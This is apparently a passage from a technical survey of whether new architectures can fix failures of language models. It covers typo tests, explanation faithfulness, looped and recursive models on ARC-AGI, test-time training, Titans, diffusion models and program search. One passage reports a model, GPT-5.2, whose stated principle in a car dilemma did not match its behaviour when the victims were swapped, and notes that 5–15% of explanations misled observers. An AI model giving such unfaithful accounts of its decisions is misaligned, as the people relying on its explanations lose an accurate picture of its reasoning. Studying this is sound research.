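To make sure some input was unfamiliar, the researchers trained a small model on simple stories without typos and then tested it on stories with typos added. With a typo in every word, the model's activations used nearly 30% more features. With typos in half the words, the average energy score rose from 528 to 569. The researchers also added typos to MMLU questions. Typos in 5% of the words lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0% and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, from 91.3% to 86.5%. In Llama, the number of active features rose as typos increased.

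These results do not yet provide a warning system, because they are averages over many texts and do not show whether the score predicts which answers will be wrong. Accuracy also may not follow the amount of unfamiliarity closely. GPT-4o mini lost about 7 points when 5% of the words had errors and only 6 more when 75% did. Some of the loss may come from disrupted recall of memorised questions, since the effect was weaker on a version of MMLU designed to avoid contamination. Typing errors also make a text look unfamiliar, but a new rule that the model has never practised might not if it is stated in ordinary words.

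### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Users cannot usually see a model's activations, but they can ask it to explain a decision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help an observer to predict what the model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other models then predict its answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

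gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right in 80% of cases without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

A plausible explanation from any source might help, so the researchers replaced each model's own explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This reduced the gain by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Explanations from other models therefore provided around nine-tenths of the benefit. Part of the remaining advantage may come from the models' access to their own written reasoning, since the advantage was smallest for the Gemma 3 models, which do not write any.

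Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, and it is, in the sense that the model's explanation contained something the outsiders' explanations lacked. But a model may produce such an explanation by working out again which facts about the patient matter, without observing its earlier reasoning. Because it uses the same weights that produced the decision, it will tend to pick the same facts.

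Explanations can also mislead. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of them led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It went straight and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, killing the men again.

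## Whether a different architecture is needed: proposals and tests

Critics such as Yann LeCun think that better training will not fix the failures of current models, because the architecture causes them. To test this, researchers have to compare a new architecture with an ordinary transformer that has the same training data and the same amount of computation. If the critics are right, the new architecture should do better. Matching the number of parameters is not enough, because a network that runs its layers ten times does ten times the computation of one that runs the same layers once.

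If a new architecture wins a fair comparison, that does not prove it is necessary, because a change in training or in the harness may work just as well. Lake and Baroni got a standard transformer to pass the "jump" test by changing only its training. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved more than the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels after OpenAI changed two settings in the harness.

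### LeCun's argument about accumulating errors

Since 2023 LeCun has argued that models that write one token at a time cannot be reliable over long answers. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, with no way back. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

P(right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, an answer of 100 tokens is right 90% of the time, one of 1,000 tokens 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never.

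The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about the assumptions. One assumption is that every token carries the same risk of error. In most text, many tokens are nearly certain once the writer has made a few decisions. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 decisive tokens, each with a 1% risk of error, and the rest carry no risk, it is right 82% of the time. However, the formula can also be too optimistic. In Tong and colleagues' map experiment, networks failed on long paths more often than their errors on the parts would predict.

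The argument also assumes that a model cannot recover from an error. A reasoning model can correct a wrong step after writing it. If it corrects nine errors in ten, e falls to 0.0001 and the 1,000-token answer is right about 90% of the time. Models do not always correct their errors, as the wrong answers about Alice's brothers showed.

An outside check helps more. If a model has a 37% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts will include at least one right answer 99% of the time, and a program that can recognise right answers will find it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, so a model with an error rate of 0.001 per line could not be expected to draft it correctly. But the proof checker Lean exposes a faulty step, which the model can then replace. LeCun's argument is therefore a good reason to check long pieces of work, but a much weaker reason to give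 up writing token by token. It is strongest where no checker exists, as with the research reports that Epoch AI asked models to write.

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns part of an image, video or text into a list of numbers that represents its content. A second network predicts the representation of a missing or future part. It can leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of individual leaves, because it does not have to predict every pixel or word. To plan, the system searches for actions whose predicted outcome lies close to the representation of the goal.

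In 2025 researchers at Meta, including LeCun, trained a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could control robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in those recordings, using them to pick up objects and move them to a place shown in a picture. It transferred what it had learned to new surroundings, although the task was simple.

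Later work from the same group compared predicting representations with predicting tokens. VL-JEPA (2025) predicts a representation of the text that describes an image or video, whereas a standard model predicts the text's tokens. With the same vision encoder and training data, VL-JEPA did better with half as many trainable parameters. LLM-JEPA (2025) keeps ordinary next-token prediction but also trains the language model to predict the representation of one version of some content from another, such as a piece of code from its English description. This improved the results of fine-tuning but required extra computation. Neither experiment tests long chains of reasoning, where LeCun's argument should apply. A JEPA that plans many steps ahead also feeds its own predictions back into itself, so its errors can build up too.

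### Looped transformers

A looped or recurrent-depth transformer escapes the limit of a fixed number of layers by running the same block of layers several times. If x is the input and h the network's current internal state, each round computes

h ← f(h, x)

with the same function f. The network can take more steps on a harder problem without writing anything down and without needing more weights.

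*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that run the same layers repeatedly with ordinary networks. On tasks such as addition and chains of lookups, a network of k layers run L times did much better than k layers run once, and nearly matched an ordinary network with k × L layers, which does the same amount of computation. For these tasks, the number of steps mattered more than the number of different weights. The k × L-layer network was better at predicting ordinary text, which depends more on stored facts.

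Looping also helps networks solve problems longer than those they were trained on. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), Fan and colleagues let the number of rounds grow with the length of the input. Their networks learned parity and kept solving it on longer strings, whereas the ordinary networks that Altabaa and colleagues trained could not learn it even on 8-bit strings. During training, however, Fan and colleagues had to specify how many rounds each problem needed.

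The Ouro models (2025), with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. They loop through their layers four times, so the larger one uses about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. Looping therefore saves memory more than computation. In controlled experiments, it improved the models' ability to combine facts but did not increase the number of facts they could store.

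Training time is one obstacle to comparing architectures. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) left a plain looped transformer out of a comparison on the ARC-AGI puzzles because training it on eight graphics processors would have taken an estimated 97 days, compared with 5 days for the paper's own recursive model.

### Small recursive models as a test case

The strongest claims for looping came from very small models. In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which they said was inspired by the brain. It has 27 million parameters and was not pre-trained on text, yet it scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A fast module handles details, and a slow module handles planning and updates only after the fast one has run several times. After each round of these updates, the model produces a grid and a score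 that determines whether it stops or refines the grid in another round.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The first result is impressive for such a small model. ARC Prize then changed one component at a time to find what produced that score.

The two-speed hierarchy contributed little. When the researchers replaced it with an ordinary transformer of the same size, without tuning any settings, the score fell by only about 5 points, and HRM's greater use of computation may explain part of that drop. Repeated refinement mattered much more. Going from one burst to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. On these puzzles, refinement helped mainly by improving training, and less by allowing more computation on a hard case at test time. A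 network trained with up to 16 bursts but allowed only one at test time beat a network trained with a single burst by more than 15 points.

When HRM solves a puzzle, it receives only the new grid and an identification code for the puzzle, not the example pairs of grids. It has to learn what rule each code stands for by training on the examples beforehand. This is fair, because every test taker may use the examples and the answers to the test grids stay hidden. But the model cannot attempt a puzzle whose code it has not trained on. When ARC Prize trained HRM on only the puzzles in the test, its score fell from 41% to 31%. Most of its performance therefore came from training on those puzzles rather than from skill carried over from others.

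The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, simplified the design to one network with about 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a separate working state. According to ARC Prize, it updates the working state several times using the question and the draft, then updates the draft, repeating this for up to 16 improvement steps. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

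The figure of 7 million leaves out most of the model's learned parameters. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.8 million parameters in the network and 448.7 million in the table that stores the puzzle codes. The table has 876,406 entries of 512 numbers each, because every rotated or recoloured version of a puzzle has its own entry.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, asked whether TRM needs two states. In earlier tests it seemed to. Networks with a single state got over 99% of their training Sudokus right but only 52.5% to 57.4% of new ones, so they had mostly memorised. Glass and colleagues kept one state but let each number in it change at its own fixed rate:

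new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × network's output

When a is 1, the number copies the latest output, and when a is 1/49, it averages over many rounds. The network may use all the numbers in its computation, but it takes its answer only from the slow-changing ones.

With the same data, parameters and computation as TRM, this version solved 3.8 percentage points more of the hard Sudokus and 8.4 points more of a mixed set of puzzles, and it tied on mazes. Because the networks differ little in anything but design, this is some of the cleaner evidence that design affects how well a network generalises. The result does not support the two-speed hierarchy that made HRM famous. Neri and colleagues made the opposite change by adding a further level to HRM, TRM and a third model, and found no consistent gain. With their small budget, all the models solved almost nothing, so their experiment does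 not settle whether an extra level helps.

Different training can achieve as much as a different design. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) raised HRM's score on the hard Sudokus from 54.5% to 96.9%, above TRM's 87.4%, by training it on more varied versions of the puzzles and having it make more guesses. The extra guesses came from altering the input and from using copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

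The most direct challenge to recursion is an experiment by the blogger mvakde, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. Mvakde trained a plain eight-layer transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model has no loop, but it scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as TRM. Like TRM, it trains on the examples from the test puzzles and learns a list of numbers for each puzzle. The table shows what happened when mvakde changed one thing at a time.

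| Version of the plain transformer | ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles |
|---|---|
| Full model | 44% |
| One position number per cell instead of three coordinates | 24% |
| No separate list of numbers for each puzzle | 24% |
| Separate training on each puzzle | 20% |

This result and ARC Prize's finding that refinement doubled HRM's score can both be right, though they seem to conflict. When ARC Prize replaced HRM's modules with an ordinary transformer, it kept the outer refinement loop, so that transformer was looped too. Looping helped within HRM's training procedure, while mvakde reached the same score by other means, including a better description of each cell's position.

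mvakde's comparison has weaknesses of its own. The mix of training puzzles differed from TRM's, and the score comes from public puzzles, where HRM scored 9 points higher than on the hidden ones. It is good evidence that a model can reach this level without recursion. To find out whether recursion adds anything, someone would have to add a loop to this transformer and give both versions the same data and computing time.

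The 76-million-parameter model in the 2026 competition, a later small model trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, more than four times TRM's score. Faisal does not describe the model's design, so its score is not evidence for or against recursion.

The same caution applies to BDH-CQ, a 150-million-parameter model from the company Pathway, which calls its design "post-Transformer". The newsletter *reasoning for a tenth of a cent*, which drew on material from Pathway, reports that BDH-CQ scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.2% at its low setting, at 11 times the cost. The comparison may help a buyer, but the models differ in size, training data and purpose, so it is not evidence for or against the design.

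### Encoding positions for greater length

Attention by itself does not account for word order, so developers add information about each token's position. This is one reason transformers fail on inputs longer than those they were trained on. For example, a network trained on numbers of up to 20 digits has never had to use the position of a 50th digit.

In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), McLeish and colleagues labelled each digit with its place in its number. The units of both numbers in a sum then have the same label, as do the tens, so the network no longer has to infer which digits belong together. They also shifted the labels by a random amount during training, so that the network was trained on high labels even when the numbers were short. Networks trained to add numbers of up to 20 digits got up to 99% of 100-digit sums right.

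For addition, a modest change to the standard design largely fixed a failure that more data had not fixed. Similarly, mvakde nearly doubled the score by giving each cell three coordinates instead of one. But in both cases the designer knew which positions correspond and built that knowledge in. A general model handles sums, poems and legal contracts, and no single way of labelling positions suits all of them. Altabaa and colleagues tried nine ways of encoding position, and none enabled their networks to handle longer inputs on every task.

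### Learning after training

A model with fixed weights can keep what it learns only in notes that its harness saves. Test-time training changes the weights instead. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) describes the usual procedure for the ARC puzzles. Researchers first train a model on many puzzles. For each new puzzle, they copy that model and train the copy on the puzzle's few examples, along with rotated or otherwise transformed versions of them, before it answers. They then discard the changes and start the next puzzle from the original weights.

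Test-time training can produce very large gains. A plain transformer with 50 million parameters, released by N8python in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, scored 9% on the ARC-AGI-1 public puzzles without test-time training and 47.75% with it. Part of the increase comes from more generous conditions, because the model with test-time training considered 128 transformed versions of each puzzle and could submit two answers.

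CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and a colleague, has no earlier training. It starts each puzzle with a randomly initialised network of 76,000 parameters and trains it on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. According to ARC Prize, it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. mvakde's transformer reached the same score when trained separately on each puzzle. Training on the test puzzles also offers a way round the limit on puzzle codes. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that TRM scored 6.67% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles after training on public puzzles and then briefly on the competition's puzzles.

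Since the procedure resets the weights each time, it gives fast learning but no lasting learning. Some newer designs build the updating into the network. In Titans, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni of Google presented at the turn of 2025, one part of the model is a small memory network M whose weights change as the model reads. For each piece of text, the model computes a cue k and a content v to store with it. It then updates a running change S, and the memory:

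S ← ηS − θ · gradient of ‖M(k) − v‖²

M ← (1 − α)M + S

The gradient is large when the memory predicts v badly, so surprising text changes the memory most. θ sets the size of the change, η sets how much of the previous change carries over, and α controls forgetting. For example, if the memory is the single number 2, the cue is 1 and the content is 5, the gradient is 2 × (2 − 5) = −6. If θ and α are both 0.1 and there is no earlier change, the memory loses a tenth of its old value and gains 0.6, which moves it closer to 5, at 0.9 × 2 + 0.6 = 2.4.

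Behrouz and colleagues trained Titans models of up to 760 million parameters and compared them with transformers of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Titans predicted text better and could find facts in texts of more than two million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, found that the full design did not always beat established ones, although the memory module consistently improved on attention alone.

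The same group's *Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea to a series of memories that update at different rates, some keeping recent details and others changing slowly. Their model Hope, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly better than Titans and clearly better than a standard transformer on tests of language and common sense. These tests measure prediction and recall, but not whether a model that learns one job and then another over several months can still do the first. Until someone tests that, notes in files, which the ARC-AGI-3 agents already use, are the better-tested way to keep what a model has learned.

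### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model writes by filling in blanks throughout a text, rather than from left to right. In training, the developers hide a random share of the tokens in a text, from a few to nearly all, and the model learns to fill them in. To write, it starts with a row of blanks and predicts all of them at once. It keeps the predictions with the highest probability, turns the rest back into blanks, and repeats this until no blanks are left.

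Diffusion models should help with the reversal curse, the failure to recall a fact in the opposite order from the training text. A diffusion model sometimes has to fill in the beginning of a sentence when the end is visible, so it is trained to predict text in both directions.

Nie and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) with LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters. They gave models a line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for the next or previous line. GPT-4o gave more than four-fifths of the next lines correctly but only about a third of the previous ones. LLaDA got about half of the next lines and slightly fewer of the previous ones. LLaDA therefore had little trouble with reversal, though it gave fewer correct lines overall. The two models differ in size and training data, so this was not a controlled test of architecture.

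Changing the training also works. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva and colleagues trained ordinary models on text in both directions, keeping names intact in the reversed copies. These models did far better on reversal tests than models given standard training with the same total computation. Lampinen and colleagues had similar success by adding model-written rephrasings and reversals to the training data. The reversal curse alone is therefore not a reason to abandon autoregressive models.

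Diffusion has a clearer advantage when data are scarce. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai and colleagues trained both kinds of model repeatedly on the same limited text. The ordinary autoregressive models did better with little computation but soon stopped improving with repetition. The diffusion models kept improving and eventually overtook them, probably because each pass hides different words and so changes what the model has to predict. A developer with plenty of text and a limited budget would still choose the ordinary design.

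Diffusion does not remove LeCun's problem either. In the basic method, the model cannot change a token once it has kept it, so an early mistake can mislead later predictions. Versions that can revise every token may do better. Glass and colleagues cite a small diffusion model with a persistent internal state that solved 99.90% of the hard Sudokus.

### Language models joined to program search

Voigt and colleagues, whose networks had trouble writing formulas of unfamiliar structure, concluded that further progress would need new methods of search. They did not test any, but others had already tried search on the ARC puzzles. A language model proposes programs that might turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. A computer runs them on the examples, and the model then tries to improve the most successful ones. When a program works on all the examples, the computer applies it to the test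 grid.

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reached about 50% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by having GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each one. GPT-4o alone scored 5% on a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Later systems needed fewer attempts. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists one by Jeremy Berman that used Grok 4 and described the rules in English instead of Python. It scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where Grok 4 alone had scored about 67% and 16%. The system also used far more computation than Grok 4 alone, so these gains do not prove that search beats longer reasoning with the same amount of computation.

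Models can also learn from the search. SOAR, which won the second-place paper prize in the 2025 competition, fine-tunes an open model on its own attempts and then searches again with the improved model. According to ARC Prize, open models reached up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1 this way, without human-written solutions.

Search can solve some puzzles without a neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a program that looks for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples, starting from basic ideas about shapes and objects. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with 30 seconds of processor time each. Combined with the neural system that had won in 2025 with 24%, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The 24% and 31.53% scores may come from different hidden puzzles, but a gain this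 large suggests that the program solved some puzzles that the network could not. The method depends on the basic ideas that Case and Danger chose, which suit coloured grids.

By late 2026 the combination no longer required a special architecture. In the competition entry by Frieder, several copies of an open language model write and test programs in separate workspaces, and another copy inspects and revises their results. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The search happens in the harness, and any model that can write code can be used. But the method needs examples to test programs against, so it does not help with tasks such as choosing a good research question.

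### Designs that might improve self-knowledge

Most of these proposals aim to improve answers. One option for self-knowledge is to add a small, separate output to the network that estimates whether the answer is right. The small recursive models have one. During training, Glass and colleagues add a penalty for wrong cells in the grid to a half-weighted penalty for wrongly predicting whether the whole grid is correct. The model uses this estimate to determine when to stop.

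The estimate can help choose between answers. Glass and colleagues review two studies that ran TRM several times on each hard Sudoku and used the confidence output to select a result. Taking the answer from whichever run stopped first gave 97% accuracy, and choosing among runs with added noise gave 98.75%, compared with 87.4% for a single run. Some of the gain comes from making more attempts. Sudoku is also an easy case, because the model trained on puzzles of exactly this kind and anyone can check a finished grid against the rules.

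A separate output does not guarantee good estimates on less uniform material, as P(IK) was poorly calibrated on new kinds of question. A separate output is also not always necessary, since models learned to match their stated confidence to their consistency without one.

The other option is a memory of past successes and failures. In the contract experiment, a record of up to eight results made several Claude models more cautious but barely better at telling feasible tasks from impossible ones. Much longer records may help more, as they did for the small model that Xiao and colleagues trained to judge other models' answers. Xiao and colleagues also found that it helped to put relevant past cases in the prompt, which requires no change to the weights.

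The same idea has worked for actions in games. Faisal reports that the winning paper of the 2026 ARC Prize, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, gives a model a complete history of what it saw and did, which the model can search with code. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a history also makes a model's confidence more accurate. The test would be simple, since the history already contains the predictions and the outcomes.

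### What developers disclose about the leading models

Many of the best open models are transformers with a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The open model in Frieder's entry, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, also uses a mixture of experts, along with sparse attention, in which each position draws on a selection of the earlier text instead of all of it. These changes mainly reduce the computation needed to run a model, and do not remedy failures of transfer or self-knowledge.

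Commercial developers publish much less. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI described the model as a transformer but withheld its size and other architectural details. Google's late-2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro describes a transformer with a sparse mixture of experts. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published enough to establish whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra loops its layers or updates a memory as it reads, so these models' results on open problems and new games cannot settle whether an ordinary transformer is enough.
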